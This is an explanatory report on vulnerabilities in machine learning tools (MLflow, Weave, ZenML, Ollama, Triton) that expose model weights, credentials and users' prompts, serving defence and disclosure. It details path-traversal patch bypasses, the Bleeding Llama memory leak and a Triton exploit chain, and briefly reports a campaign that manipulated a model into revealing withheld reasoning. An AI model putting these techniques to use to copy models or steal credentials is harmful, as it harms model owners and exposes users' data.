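# Security flaws in machine learning tools that leak models or help attackers copy them

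## What is a model artefact, and how can a software bug give it away?

A model artefact is any file or record that people produce in building a machine learning model. The most valuable is the file that holds the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the trained model behaves. Other artefacts include configuration files, logs, half-finished copies of the model and the data it learned from. Ordinary programs store these artefacts, catalogue them, move them between machines and load them to answer requests. Some bugs in these programs let an attacker read the files, or run code on the machine that holds them, and the attacker can then copy the model.

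The value of a copied model depends on how much the original cost to make. In a report on protecting the weights of the most capable models, the research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who obtains the weights avoids that cost. They still need to know the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of layers that the weights fit into, and they need computers to run it, which are cheap by comparison.

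### One model, from training run to user

An insurer, for example, might want a model to answer questions about claims. It could download a public base model with 7 billion parameters (learned numbers) and fine-tune it, which means training it further, on the insurer's own case files.

The training program, built on a framework such as PyTorch, reads the base weights, the case files and a configuration file that fixes the model's structure and the training settings. If the job needs several machines, a system such as Ray divides the work among them. The program writes logs and periodically saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the weights so far, so that a crash does not erase all its progress. It uses an access token, a string that works like a password, to reach the storage that holds these files. Checkpoints tend to remain after the run ends, and RAND lists them among the extra copies that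 a security team may not know exist.

The insurer's data scientists will do many training runs before they get a model they are satisfied with, so they use an experiment tracker, software that records which settings and data each run used and how well the resulting model performed. A tracker often stores the output files too, or at least their addresses. The data scientists then add the best model to a model registry, a service that stores and versions trained models. The registry holds the artefacts in their most useful form, with the finished weights, the matching configuration and a label showing which version is in use. MLflow, a widely used open-source program, is both a tracker and a registry, so a single installation can hold the experiments and the finished model.

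Next, an inference server such as TorchServe loads the model and uses it to answer requests. The machine's memory now holds the weights in a form the processor can use, along with current users' questions and answers. Ordinary disk encryption doesn't protect the weights while they are in memory. The policyholder sees only text, though some services also return the probabilities that the model gave to alternative words.

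The insurer then repeats the process, because claims rules change and the model becomes outdated. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a cycle of continuous training, testing, monitoring and updating, and assigns security duties to eight roles, from business stakeholders and data engineers to a dedicated security engineer. Each cycle adds checkpoints, logs and versions that many people and programs need to access.

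At every stop, some program has permission to read the artefacts because its job requires it. A leak happens when a bug lets an outsider use that permission. A path traversal flaw lets an outsider retrieve files from outside the folder to which the program should limit requests. Unsafe deserialisation rebuilds objects from a file in a way that can run code hidden in it, so an attacker who supplies the file can act with the program's permissions. An out-of-bounds read makes the program return memory beyond the data it was given, which on an inference server may include pieces of the model or of other people's questions. How much these bugs expose depends on the service identity, the account the program runs under in a cloud. If that account can read every model in the company, an attacker who controls the program can too.

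In November 2023 the security firm Protect AI disclosed nearly a dozen critical flaws in the machine learning platforms Ray, MLflow, ModelDB and H2O-3, according to Dark Reading's *Unpatched Critical Vulnerabilities Open AI Models to Takeover*. One flaw in Ray let an attacker read any file on the system, and one in H2O-3 let an attacker run code by having the platform import a model. The maintainers had fixed both by the time of the disclosure, but some of the other flaws were still open.

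### Copying the file and rebuilding the model

All of those bugs lead to model theft, which means copying the stored artefact itself. The thief gets the same numbers as the owner, so the copy behaves the same way. The owner keeps the original and may not notice the theft.

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, defines model extraction as cloning a deployed model by querying it repeatedly and observing its outputs. For software flaws, a slightly wider definition is more useful: rebuilding a model, or part of it, from its outputs or other observations, such as server response times or scraps of memory, without copying the file. The most common method is distillation, which means training one model on another model's outputs. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, notes that distillation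 is not usually considered an attack, although many providers forbid it in their terms of service.

*MirageNet* (2026) proposes a way to guard models that run on hardware outside the owner's control. An adversary can simply steal an unprotected model. If the protection works, the adversary has to resort to extraction, which means sending queries, collecting the answers and training a replica. Extraction is slower and less exact than theft, though how much less exact is in dispute. RAND interviewed 32 experts for its report, and those who commented on recovering weights through queries gave answers "ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible".

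A bug can help an attacker extract a model without revealing any of its weights. The survey distinguishes attackers who know something about the training data, or have a similar dataset, from those who must make up queries and refine them by trial and error. A bug that leaks a folder of training files puts an attacker in the first group.

### Sizes, and why a small file can matter as much as a large one

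The size of a weights file is the number of parameters times the number of bytes each one takes up. Eight bits make a byte, so a 16-bit parameter needs two bytes and an 8-bit parameter needs one.

| Artefact | Parameters | Bytes per parameter | Size | Time to copy at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits | 7 billion | 2 | 14 GB | just under 2 minutes |
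| 1-trillion-parameter model at 8 bits | 1 trillion | 1 | 1 TB | about 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Small adapter at 16 bits | 4.2 million | 2 | 8.4 MB | under a tenth of a second |

The owner can shrink the model by quantising it, which means storing each parameter less precisely, with fewer bits. At 4 bits per parameter, the insurer's 14 GB model shrinks to 3.5 GB.

The adapter in the last row of the table is a small set of extra weights, produced by fine-tuning, that is added to a base model. Suppose one layer of the base model contains a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, nearly 17 million in all. A common kind of adapter leaves this grid unchanged and stores a learned correction to it as two thin grids, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. Multiplying them gives a full-sized grid, but together they hold only 65,536 numbers. If the model has 32 layers and the adapter corrects two grids in each, the adapter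 has 64 × 65,536, or about 4.2 million, parameters, which is 0.06% of the number in the base model.

The 8.4 MB adapter is nearly all the insurer has to protect, because anyone can download the base model and a thief who combines the two can run the insurer's model in full. RAND argues that the size of frontier models, whose weights run to terabytes, makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. It recommends physical limits on the bandwidth between machines that hold weights and the outside world. Those limits are sensible for terabytes of weights, but they do very little to protect an adapter the size of a few photographs.

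Logs and configuration files are smaller still. They can reveal the architecture, the data sources, and which settings worked or failed. A competitor would otherwise have to pay for the same experiments to learn this. RAND considers architecture harder to secure than weights, partly because so many engineers need to know it and partly because it is simple enough for one of them to memorise.

An access token gives whoever holds it the access its issuer allowed. In 2023 Microsoft exposed 38 TB of confidential data, including backups of employees' workstations that contained passwords and keys, because one token for its Azure cloud carried wider permissions than intended. By the arithmetic above, 38 TB is enough space for about 2,700 copies of the insurer's model. A leaked log that contains such a token can therefore do more damage than a stolen checkpoint.

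### Identifiers, scores and grades of evidence

Security researchers describe flaws with three public systems, and their abbreviations are easy to mix up.

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier names one particular flaw by year and serial number, so that the finder, the vendor and the customer can be sure they mean the same bug. Each of Protect AI's 2023 findings received one. An identifier shows that somebody reported a flaw and that a body authorised to issue identifiers accepted the report, but not whether anyone has used the flaw.

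A CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) score rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The scorer answers set questions about whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attacker needs an account, whether a user has to do something first, and how badly the flaw harms the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. In version 3.1, scores from 7.0 count as high and scores from 9.0 as critical. A flaw that lets any stranger on the network read every file on a server, but do nothing else, typically scores 7.5. If the stranger can also run code and take the server down, the score is 9.8. Both flaws may do the same damage to a company whose main asset is a model file on that server. Scores are also judgements, and scorers differ. Dark Reading, for example, described the file-reading flaw in Ray as critical.

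CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a catalogue of types of mistake. Path traversal is CWE-22, an out-of-bounds read is CWE-125 and unsafe deserialisation is CWE-502. Two flaws in unrelated products have different CVE identifiers, but they share a CWE number if they result from the same type of mistake.

None of the three systems shows whether anyone has stolen a model. Sorting the evidence into three grades helps answer that question. A *demonstrated flaw* is one that researchers have successfully used in an attack, usually on their own test installation. An *exploited flaw* is one that somebody has used against other people's systems. A *confirmed theft* is one where the owner, an investigator or a court has established that an intruder copied a particular artefact.

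Evidence that attackers exploited a flaw does not prove that they stole a model. Intruders often want something else. According to RAND, attackers who exploited flaws in Ray gained access to models and sensitive data, but they also stole computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Access to a file does not prove that anyone took it, and exposure proves even less, since a folder can be left open for years without anyone finding it. In 2024 RAND found that real-world examples of attacks on AI infrastructure were still scarce, but warned readers not to take comfort from that, because a young field is probably more vulnerable than an old one. The warning is reasonable, but it is not evidence that a model has been stolen.

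### Losses that are not tooling flaws

Some of the best-known leaks involved no software flaw. At the end of January 2024, people were trying to work out the origin of "Miqu", a strong language model that had appeared online. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, explained that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The leak was a quantised, watermarked copy of an old model, but in some tests it beat the strongest version of Mistral Medium, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

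Meta's LLaMA also leaked, though it is less certain who was responsible. Meta released the model in February 2023 for download by approved researchers, according to a letter to the company from members of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). CyberScoop reported that a download link appeared on the message board 4chan the following month and spread quickly. Someone with approved access most likely passed the files on. RAND cites the Mistral and LLaMA leaks for its count of "at least one known case (and arguably two)" in which a leading model of its time leaked irreversibly. A patch would not have prevented the Mistral leak, and probably would not have prevented the LLaMA leak either.

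Distillation through ordinary paid use also falls outside this report's scope, because it needs only a model's answers, which any customer can buy without exploiting a bug. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) reports that Musk admitted in court on 30 April 2026 that his company xAI had to some extent distilled OpenAI's models. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI have since accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale, partly through premium subscriptions bought in bulk and shared among teams of developers. If the allegation is right, the companies broke the terms of use.

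The boundary is not perfectly sharp. Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three of the same firms had drawn over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is fraud against the sign-up process, and the model gave only the kind of answers it gives everyone. A campaign that OpenAI disclosed on 30 September 2026 in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* is harder to place. OpenAI reported that the operators had broken no encryption and compromised no database, but had manipulated exchanges with the model until it reproduced its protected reasoning, the internal working that OpenAI withholds from the final answer. Because the operators obtained something the product is designed to withhold, the campaign is closer to exploiting a flaw in the interface than to using it heavily.

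## How do experiment trackers and model registries let outsiders read stored models?

An experiment tracker keeps short records of each run in a database. Large files, such as checkpoints, logs and finished weights, go into an artefact store, which may be a folder on the server's disk or a cloud storage bucket. A model registry adds an entry for each version of a model, with a name, a version number and a "source", which is the address of the folder that holds that version's files.

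When one of the insurer's data scientists downloads a model, her browser usually sends the request to the tracker's web server, which reads the file from the store using its own service account and passes it on. Because the server handles requests for every project, that account needs permission to read the whole store. These requests all reach the storage system from the same account, whether a data scientist or a stranger started them. The tracker's own code therefore has to enforce any rules about who may read which model, and if that code is wrong, no other check prevents unauthorized access.

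According to Protect AI's *Hacking AI* (2023), a series of posts about MLflow, the program had no authentication in early 2023 and no built-in way to add any, so anyone who could open the server's web page could download a model. The firm also published a tool that copies every artefact on such a server. Its walkthrough ends with the download of a whole model, while the published demonstrations of MLflow's file-reading flaws end with something smaller, usually a key or a system file.

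If an MLflow server has no login, strangers can already download the models in the tracker, so a file-reading flaw puts those models at little extra risk. The flaw does expose everything else the server's account can read, including passwords, cloud credentials and keys to other machines, some of which open stores that hold more models. If the owner has put a login in front of MLflow, the flaw lets anyone with an ordinary account read files unrelated to their work.

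### Path traversal, step by step

If a tracker keeps the files of run 7 in one folder and unrelated files in another, the server should serve only files from the run's folder.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended folder | `/tracker/artefacts/run-7/` |
| Name in an ordinary request | `chart.png` |
| Name in a traversal request | `../../canteen/menu.txt` |
| Path after the server joins folder and name | `/tracker/artefacts/run-7/../../canteen/menu.txt` |
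| Path after the operating system resolves it | `/tracker/canteen/menu.txt` |

Two dots mean "the folder above". The operating system reads the joined path from left to right. It enters `run-7`, goes up two levels to `/tracker`, and then enters `canteen`. The server opens the menu and returns it just as it would have returned the chart.

The server is missing a check that the resolved path is inside the intended folder. If it isn't, the server should refuse the request. The server has to resolve the dots before checking, because the joined path in the table begins with `/tracker/artefacts/run-7/` and would pass if checked first.

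GitLab's *CVE-2023-30172* (2023) describes a path traversal flaw in the MLflow call that downloads a run's artefacts, in versions up to 2.0.1. By the time Protect AI tested MLflow, that call had a guard against traversal, and the firm's researchers failed to get past it.

### MLflow's patches and the ways around them

An attacker could also read files on the server through a second, undocumented MLflow call, which downloaded the files of a registered model version. The call took a plain file name and looked for it in the version's source folder. Whoever registers a version also supplies its source, so an attacker could name any folder on the server as the source and then request a file in it. The guard on the older call blocked paths that led outside the source folder, but this attack didn't need such a path because the attacker had chosen the folder.

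This flaw is CVE-2023-1177. Protect AI used it to read a private SSH key, a file that lets its holder log in to a machine, from its own test installation. The maintainers' advisory, OSV's *GHSA-xg73-94fp-g449* (2023), says the flaw also exposes files in any remote location the server can reach. It scores the flaw at 9.8 and lists MLflow 2.2.1, released on 2 March 2023, as the fixed version. The flaw did not affect Databricks' managed MLflow or MLflow on Azure Machine Learning, which don't use the commands that contained it. Protect AI's announcement, *AIØD*, warned that hackers could steal a company's models. Protect AI demonstrated only reading the SSH key, but model theft is plausible because the call is designed to return model files.

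The details became public on 23 March 2023, and the first bypass followed four days later. The patch was meant to recognise sources on the server's own disk by how the path began. A contributor to the bug-bounty site huntr found that inserting a single dot, which means "this folder" and doesn't change where the path leads, bypassed the check. Protect AI reported that this again let an outsider download arbitrary files. GitLab's *CVE-2023-2780* (2023), the entry for a bypass of the CVE-2023-1177 fix, lists 2.3.0 as the fixed version.

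On 20 April another researcher reported that the checks didn't cover remote stores. An attacker could add "../" sequences to the end of a remote artefact server's address and read other files on that machine. NIST's *BF Specification of CVE-2023-2356* attributes the flaw to missing code in the function that validated sources, which did not reject relative paths in such addresses. The maintainers fixed this in 2.3.1. Protect AI worked out the flaw by reading the patch, and its account does not show a model being copied.

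The advisories and OSV's *GHSA-83fm-w79m-64r5* list 2.3.1 as the version with the last fix for these holes. Protect AI, however, wrote in its June post that 2.2.3 had closed them all and that 2.3.0, then the current version, was patched. A company that relied on the post and stopped upgrading at 2.3.0 would still have been exposed.

The next bypasses used the extra parts that can follow the path in a web address, after a semicolon, a question mark or a hash sign. MLflow validated the path but later used these parts as well when it worked out which file to open. After the maintainers fixed one version of this problem (CVE-2023-6909), researchers found that they could put the climbing dots behind a hash sign instead of a question mark. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mlflow package* lists several variants from 2024, including one that used a semicolon. Version 2.11.3 fixed one form of the hash-sign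 flaw. Protect AI's *Path Traversal Bypass in Artifact Retrieval* (2024) reports that another form still worked in 2.11.0 for anyone who could create an experiment and choose where its artefacts went, and gives 2.12.1 as the fix.

Other tricks in GitLab's list depend on how an address is written. A web address can represent a character by a code, and MLflow handled these codes inconsistently, using the original address after running the check. This defeated the same function that CIRCL's *GHSA-x422-6qhv-p29g* (2023) names in connection with CVE-2023-2356. MLflow also mistook some local addresses for remote ones and so applied the wrong check. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported another bypass that January, which worked only when MLflow ran on certain operating systems. In 2025 GitLab added to its list a flaw in how MLflow 2.15.1 handled addresses for dbfs, Databricks' file storage. MLflow again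 checked the path and ignored the parts of the address after it.

For files on the server's own disk, resolving each path before comparing it with the permitted folder would probably have stopped most of these spelling tricks. Remote stores are harder to protect because another machine resolves the path. All of these flaws have been demonstrated, but the advisories describe reading system files and other arbitrary files, not copying a model.

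Two later path flaws did more than expose files. In October 2025 Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Tracking Server Model Creation Directory Traversal Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) reported that an outsider with no account could run code on the server, because MLflow used a path from the request in file operations without validating it. The finder had told the maintainers in May, and they issued an update. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2033* (2026) describes the same kind of mistake in MLflow's artefact handling. Either flaw would give an attacker access to the stored models, though neither advisory describes anyone copying them.

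The 2026 bypass of the source check, CVE-2026-2614, relied on a label rather than on how the source was spelled. MLflow's registry stores prompts, the written instructions developers give to language models, alongside models. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-2614*, MLflow skipped the source check if a request labelled the new entry as a prompt. The download code then served files from that source without checking the label. This let an outsider with no account read arbitrary files, as in 2023. The maintainers fixed the flaw in MLflow 3.10.0. Its severity score is 7.5, compared with 9.8 for CVE-2023-1177.

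The most recent entry in the series is CVE-2026-116690, published on 27 October 2026. A vulnerability-scanner listing, *MLflow 3.10.0-3.16.1*, classes it as an arbitrary file read in those versions. The first of these, 3.10.0, is also the release that closed the prompt loophole. That may be a coincidence, but a company that upgraded to 3.10.0 to escape one file-reading flaw moved to a version listed as having another.

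### The MLflow flaw that attackers used

Attackers have exploited a different MLflow flaw, CVE-2026-64849, which exposes models through the server's credentials. MLflow has a feature called a webhook, which sends a message to a web address of the user's choice when something happens in the registry, such as the arrival of a new model version. A test function sends a trial message and shows the reply. This is dangerous because the address may be one that only the server can reach. For instance, cloud machines collect temporary credentials from the metadata service, an internal address that outsiders can't contact.

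MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), the official record of the flaw, explains that MLflow checked only the original address, then followed any redirect and looked up the server's name a second time. The message could therefore go to a different address from the one that passed the check. Users without an account could run the test function and see the reply. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3, and the maintainers fixed it in version 3.15.0.

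Arghire's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* reports that the security firm watchTowr found attackers using the flaw within hours of it receiving a CVE number, and warned that they were taking cloud credentials and secrets. The attackers had found a way past a protection that the maintainers added in version 3.10.0. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 19 August 2026, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026).

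Attackers have exploited this flaw, but none of these accounts reports a stolen model. The credentials belong to the server's service identity. If the server uses that identity to reach its artefact store, anyone holding the credentials can copy the models from the store without using MLflow again. In 2023 the maintainers had advised users to restrict the server's cloud credentials to files related to MLflow. This helps protect the rest of the company, but not the models, because the server has to be able to read them.

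### Weave: from a low-privileged account to an administrator's key

Weave is a Weights & Biases toolkit for evaluating and tracking applications built on language models. *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza*, by security researchers at the software firm JFrog, describes a path traversal vulnerability in Weave, CVE-2024-7340. An attacker needed only a low-privilege account to exploit it. Weights & Biases fixed the flaw in version 0.50.8.

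Weave's code compared the requested path with the permitted folder before resolving the double dots, which is the ordering mistake described above. It then passed the path to a library function designed to keep paths inside a specified folder. This should have caught the problem, but Weave's code specified the top of the disk. That folder contains every file on the machine, so the function did not block access to any of them.

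JFrog's researchers used the flaw on a server where Weave ran as part of the Weights & Biases Server. They read a database file that held users' access keys in plain text. If the file contains an administrator's key that is still active, an attacker can use it to become an administrator. JFrog's account shows the file's contents but does not show a model being copied. The researchers were more worried that an attacker with administrator access could alter models in the registry to run hidden code on the machines of colleagues who opened them. That attack depends on unsafe deserialisation.

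A traversal flaw that can't read weights may still help an attacker reach them by exposing passwords or configuration files. JFrog also found three traversal flaws in Mage, a tool for building data pipelines, that let users with view-only accounts read files across the system. Two worked through Mage's ordinary file and interaction calls, and the third through its call for reading files from a code repository. That call opened each file as text, so an attacker couldn't use it to retrieve most weights, which are stored as binary files, but could still read passwords and configuration files stored as text.

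### ZenML: reading models without touching a file path

ZenML is a framework for building machine learning pipelines and tracking the models they produce. Its paid version, ZenML Cloud, hosts separate servers, called tenants, for its customers. Each tenant belongs to an organisation, and each user has a role that determines what they can view or change.

JFrog found that a user with view-only access to somebody else's tenant in ZenML Cloud could become its administrator. Any user could set up their own organisation and create roles in it. The request to create a role included both an organisation and a tenant, but ZenML Cloud didn't check that the tenant belonged to that organisation. An attacker could therefore create a powerful role in their own organisation, apply it to the victim's tenant and assign it to themselves, all without manipulating any file paths.

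With administrator access, the attacker could read the tenant's stored models and its secrets, which might include the credentials for the artefact store. JFrog presents this as an attack scenario and doesn't report copying anyone's model. ZenML fixed the flaw promptly. The flaw has no CVE identifier because it was in a hosted service, so a customer who relies on CVE lists would not have heard of it.

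MLflow has had permission flaws since it added a login. GitLab lists one in versions up to 3.9.0 that let any logged-in user see every model version in the registry, whatever their permissions. This flaw reveals the names and versions of models, but not the files. GitLab also lists a more serious flaw, in which a configuration file contained default credentials that an outsider could use to log in as the administrator and run code.

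The second part of JFrog's *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* (2024) reported that in many machine learning services any authenticated user effectively has an administrator's permissions, and that some services have no authorisation mechanism. It also showed registry credentials stored on a data scientist's machine. An attacker who takes over that machine can use them to log in to the registry and download the models.

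## How do inference servers leak the models and memory they hold?

An inference server keeps its own copy of every model it runs, so a model can leak from the server even if the company has secured its model registry. An attacker who reads the server's memory can also find users' questions and the keys the server needs to reach other services.

Most inference servers accept requests to load, copy or delete models, as well as requests for answers. Some of the worst leaks happen because a stranger who can request answers can also send these management requests.

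### A function that sends models anywhere

Ollama is a popular open-source program for running language models on one's own hardware. Its push function uploads a stored model to a registry so that other people can use it, and whoever makes the request chooses the registry. In October 2024, the security firm Oligo reported in *More Models, More ProbLLMs* that Ollama neither required a password to push a model nor checked where the model was going. Anyone who could reach the server could have it upload a private model to their own machine.

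Oligo's claim that a single request could take every model on the server is probably an exaggeration. The function pushes one named model at a time, according to *Bleeding Llama* (2026), a technical report by Cyera, another security firm. This limit gives the owner little protection, because a thief can repeat the request for other models.

Oligo found that a stranger could make Ollama's pull function, which downloads models to the server, fetch a model from any machine. The stranger could then plant a tampered model or fill up the disk. Ollama versions before 0.1.34 had a more serious flaw, CVE-2024-37032, which the cloud security firm Wiz disclosed in June 2024. Wiz's *Probllama* explains that a path traversal mistake let an attacker overwrite files on the server and, from there, run code. Wiz lists stealing and modifying models among the possible consequences.

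Oligo reported six problems to Ollama's maintainers in May 2024. They accepted four, which received CVE identifiers, and disputed the other two.

| Problem | What an attacker could do | Maintainers' response |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-39720 | Crash the server with a malformed model file | Accepted, fixed in 0.1.46 |
| CVE-2024-39721 | Tie up the processor until the server stops responding | Accepted and fixed |
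| CVE-2024-39722 | Find out which files exist on the server | Accepted, fixed in 0.1.46 |
| CVE-2024-39719 | Find out which files exist on the server | Accepted, but still open in 0.3.14 |
| Push to any address | Copy stored models | Disputed, no CVE |
| Pull from any address | Plant a tampered model or fill the disk | Disputed, no CVE |

Oligo contradicts itself about the fixes. It says version 0.1.47 patched all four accepted flaws, but then lists CVE-2024-39719 as unfixed in 0.3.14, a much later release.

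One problem lets people copy a model, but CVE lists don't include it because, like the ZenML flaw, it has no CVE identifier. None of the four flaws that have identifiers allows copying.

Ollama's maintainers disputed the push and pull problems on the grounds that operators should limit access themselves. They wrote that "we do recommend folks filter which endpoints are exposed to end-users", using a proxy or similar program in front of Ollama. (An endpoint is an address at which a server offers one of its functions.) On this view, the push function works as intended, and an operator who opens it to strangers has misconfigured the server.

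Oligo replied that many operators don't know they need a filter, and that Ollama's documentation did not explain this. Ollama also offers all its functions on one port, the numbered channel on which a program accepts connections. Oligo points out that two other inference servers, TorchServe and Triton, put their management functions on a separate port. An operator can close that port with a single firewall rule, whereas an Ollama operator needs a proxy that inspects each request and decides whether to let it through. I think Oligo would have the stronger argument, except that a password prompt would annoy the many people who run Ollama only for themselves, on a laptop that nobody else can reach.

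The dispute has led to few changes in the software. Oligo lists the push problem as affecting versions up to 0.1.34, but that was just the latest release when it began its research. OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) records that the standard distribution still has no authentication on the functions for creating and pushing models.

### Bleeding Llama: a file that claims to be bigger than it is

An out-of-bounds read happens when a program relies on an incorrect size for some data. Cyera found one in Ollama's create function, which builds a model from an uploaded file, and named it Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482).

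The uploaded file is in GGUF, a common format for storing language models. It begins with a description of its contents, followed by the model's weights, which are stored in grids called tensors. The description gives each tensor's shape. Multiplying the dimensions gives the number of elements, or individual numbers, so a 10 by 100 tensor should have 1,000 elements.

Users can ask Ollama to convert the weights to a different precision while it builds the model. To do so, Ollama places the uploaded data in a buffer, a stretch of memory set aside for it, and reads as many elements as the description declares. Before the fix, it didn't check that the file contained that many. Suppose someone uploads a file that declares 1,000 elements of two bytes each but contains only 40:

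| | Elements | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Declared in the file's description | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Present in the file | 40 | 80 |
| Read from memory beyond the file's data | 960 | 1,920 |

The 1,920 extra bytes are whatever the program had stored next to the buffer. They could hold about 300 words of English, perhaps part of another user's conversation. Ollama treats these bytes as weights, converts them along with the 40 real elements and saves everything in a new model file. If the conversion goes from two bytes per element to four, it loses no information, so anyone with the file can recover the original bytes. The attacker then uses the push function to send the file to their own machine.

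Ollama is written in Go, which normally stops a program that tries to read past the end of its data. Go's "unsafe" package switches this protection off, and Cyera reports that Ollama used it only in the code with the flaw. Version 0.17.1 fixes the flaw by comparing the declared number of elements with the real size of the data before converting anything.

An earlier bug, CVE-2024-39720 (the crash in Oligo's list), was also an out-of-bounds read that a malformed GGUF file triggered through the create function. The maintainers fixed that bug in 2024, but OSV lists every version before 0.17.1 as vulnerable to Bleeding Llama.

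### What came out of the memory

Cyera tested the attack on an Ollama server with three users and a copy of Llama 3.1. Cyera's file declared one million elements but contained only a fraction of that number. The model file that came back held users' prompts, other models' system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to a program, often including passwords and keys). Cyera did not show any stolen weights.

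This demonstration probably couldn't have captured a whole model, because it read too little memory. One million elements of two bytes each come to 2 MB, and the insurer's 14 GB model is 7,000 times as large. Cyera writes that an attacker can extract the entire memory of the Ollama process, but a much longer read would probably crash the program by reaching memory it isn't allowed to access. The weights may not be in the memory that Bleeding Llama reads anyway. It reads the computer's ordinary memory, and according to Ollama's documentation, a model can be held entirely on the graphics card. An 8.4 MB adapter is a more realistic size to target, though nobody has reported recovering one.

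An attacker who wants the weights has an easier route than Bleeding Llama, because the flaw depends on the push function, and anyone who can use that function can already push the stored models. The flaw also exposes contents of memory that were never in a model file. For the insurer, these might include policyholders' questions and a key to the cloud storage where it keeps its other models. Cyera also warns that when engineers connect Ollama to coding assistants, the source code and documents that these tools read pass through the server's memory.

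Upgrading Ollama to 0.17.1 fixes the memory leak but leaves the push function open to anyone who can reach it. The blogger NewMaxx therefore advises operators to restrict network access first and then patch, in the guide *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (2026). This is sensible for any Ollama server that holds a private model.

Many operators had no reason to update quickly. Cyera reported the flaw on 2 February 2026. The maintainers shared a fix on 25 February and, according to NewMaxx, released it that day without marking it as a security update. Cyera had trouble getting a CVE identifier from MITRE, the organisation that runs the CVE system, and got one from Echo, another authorised body, at the end of April. For about two months, the corrected code was public while the people who needed it had no warning. Anyone who compared the old and new versions could have worked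 out the flaw, as Protect AI did with one of MLflow's patches.

On 10 May NewMaxx knew of no confirmed attacks on real victims. By the grades set out earlier, Bleeding Llama is a demonstrated flaw.

### Two identifiers for what may be one bug

On 22 April 2026, shortly before Cyera's flaw received its identifier, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University published *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026), a warning about CVE-2026-5757. This flaw works in almost exactly the same way as Cyera's. Ollama accepts the element count in an uploaded GGUF file without checking it, reads past the end of the data during conversion, and saves the extra memory in a model that an attacker can push to another server. Jeremy Brown found the flaw with the help of AI. CERT/CC notified Ollama on 9 February, a week after Cyera's report, but got no response and wrote that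 no patch was available.

The two identifiers probably refer to the same bug, which Cyera and Brown found independently. The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-5757* (2026) lists only version 0.13.5 as affected, and Bleeding Llama also affects that version. If the bugs are the same, a fix had been available for eight weeks when CERT/CC wrote that there wasn't one.

CERT/CC says CVE-2026-5757 lets an attacker write to memory as well as read it, which could let them take over the server. OSV's description of Bleeding Llama mentions only reading. The severity score for CVE-2026-5757 doesn't support the claim about writing, because it lists no effect on the system's integrity. CERT/CC may have meant only that Ollama writes the stray data into a new file.

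NewMaxx noted in May that neither the maintainers nor the researchers had explained how the two flaws were related. CERT/CC has not revised its warning to mention Bleeding Llama or version 0.17.1. An operator should install 0.17.1 or later, but can't be certain that the update fixes everything Brown reported.

Tenable's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) gives Bleeding Llama a severity score of 9.1 under CVSS 3.1 and 8.8 under CVSS 4.0, while CVE-2026-5757 has a score of 7.5 under CVSS 3.1. The CVSS 3.1 scores differ only because Bleeding Llama's scorer judged that the attack can also knock the server offline. Both scorers gave the leak of confidential data the highest rating.

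### Who can reach an Ollama server?

All of these attacks require a connection to the server, so it matters whether Ollama accepts connections from other machines by default. Cyera writes that it listens on all network interfaces, but Ollama's documentation gives the default address as 127.0.0.1, which only programs on the same computer can reach. OSV agrees with the documentation but adds that many operators change the setting.

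Wiz found that an ordinary Linux installation of the server accepts only local connections, while the Docker version listens on all network interfaces and runs with root privileges, the highest level of access. Docker packages a program together with everything it needs to run. A Docker container still can't be reached from outside until somebody connects its port to the outside, but people do this when they want to use the server from another machine.

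A person who installs Ollama on a laptop and keeps the default settings is therefore safe from strangers on the internet. The insurer is more exposed because it wants its staff to share one server. It has to open Ollama to its network, and Ollama doesn't require a password. Cyera estimates that 300,000 servers are on the public internet, which suggests that many operators have opened theirs beyond their own networks.

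### Triton: from an error message to control of the server

Companies use Triton, Nvidia's inference server, to run many models at once. In August 2025, researchers at Wiz reported that an attacker without an account could take control of it by combining several flaws, the first of which revealed only a name.

Triton passes some of its work to a separate program called the Python backend. The two exchange data through shared memory, a region both can read and write, because this is faster than copying it back and forth. Each region has a name, and Triton gives this internal region a long random name that an outsider couldn't guess.

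In the first step, CVE-2025-23320, an oversized request triggered an error message that included the full name of the internal region. The second step used a legitimate feature of Triton that lets customers' programs register their own shared memory regions by name, so that they can submit large inputs and collect answers quickly. Triton didn't check that a region belonged to the program registering it, so an attacker could register Triton's internal region and then read and change its contents through ordinary requests for answers.

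That region contained the messages between Triton and the backend, and records of where data was stored in memory. An attacker who corrupted them could make the backend write out of bounds (CVE-2025-23319) and read out of bounds (CVE-2025-23334), and could eventually run code. Code that runs with the server's permissions can copy any model the server can load. Wiz reported this as a way to take over the server and named model theft as one of the dangers, but did not report an actual theft.

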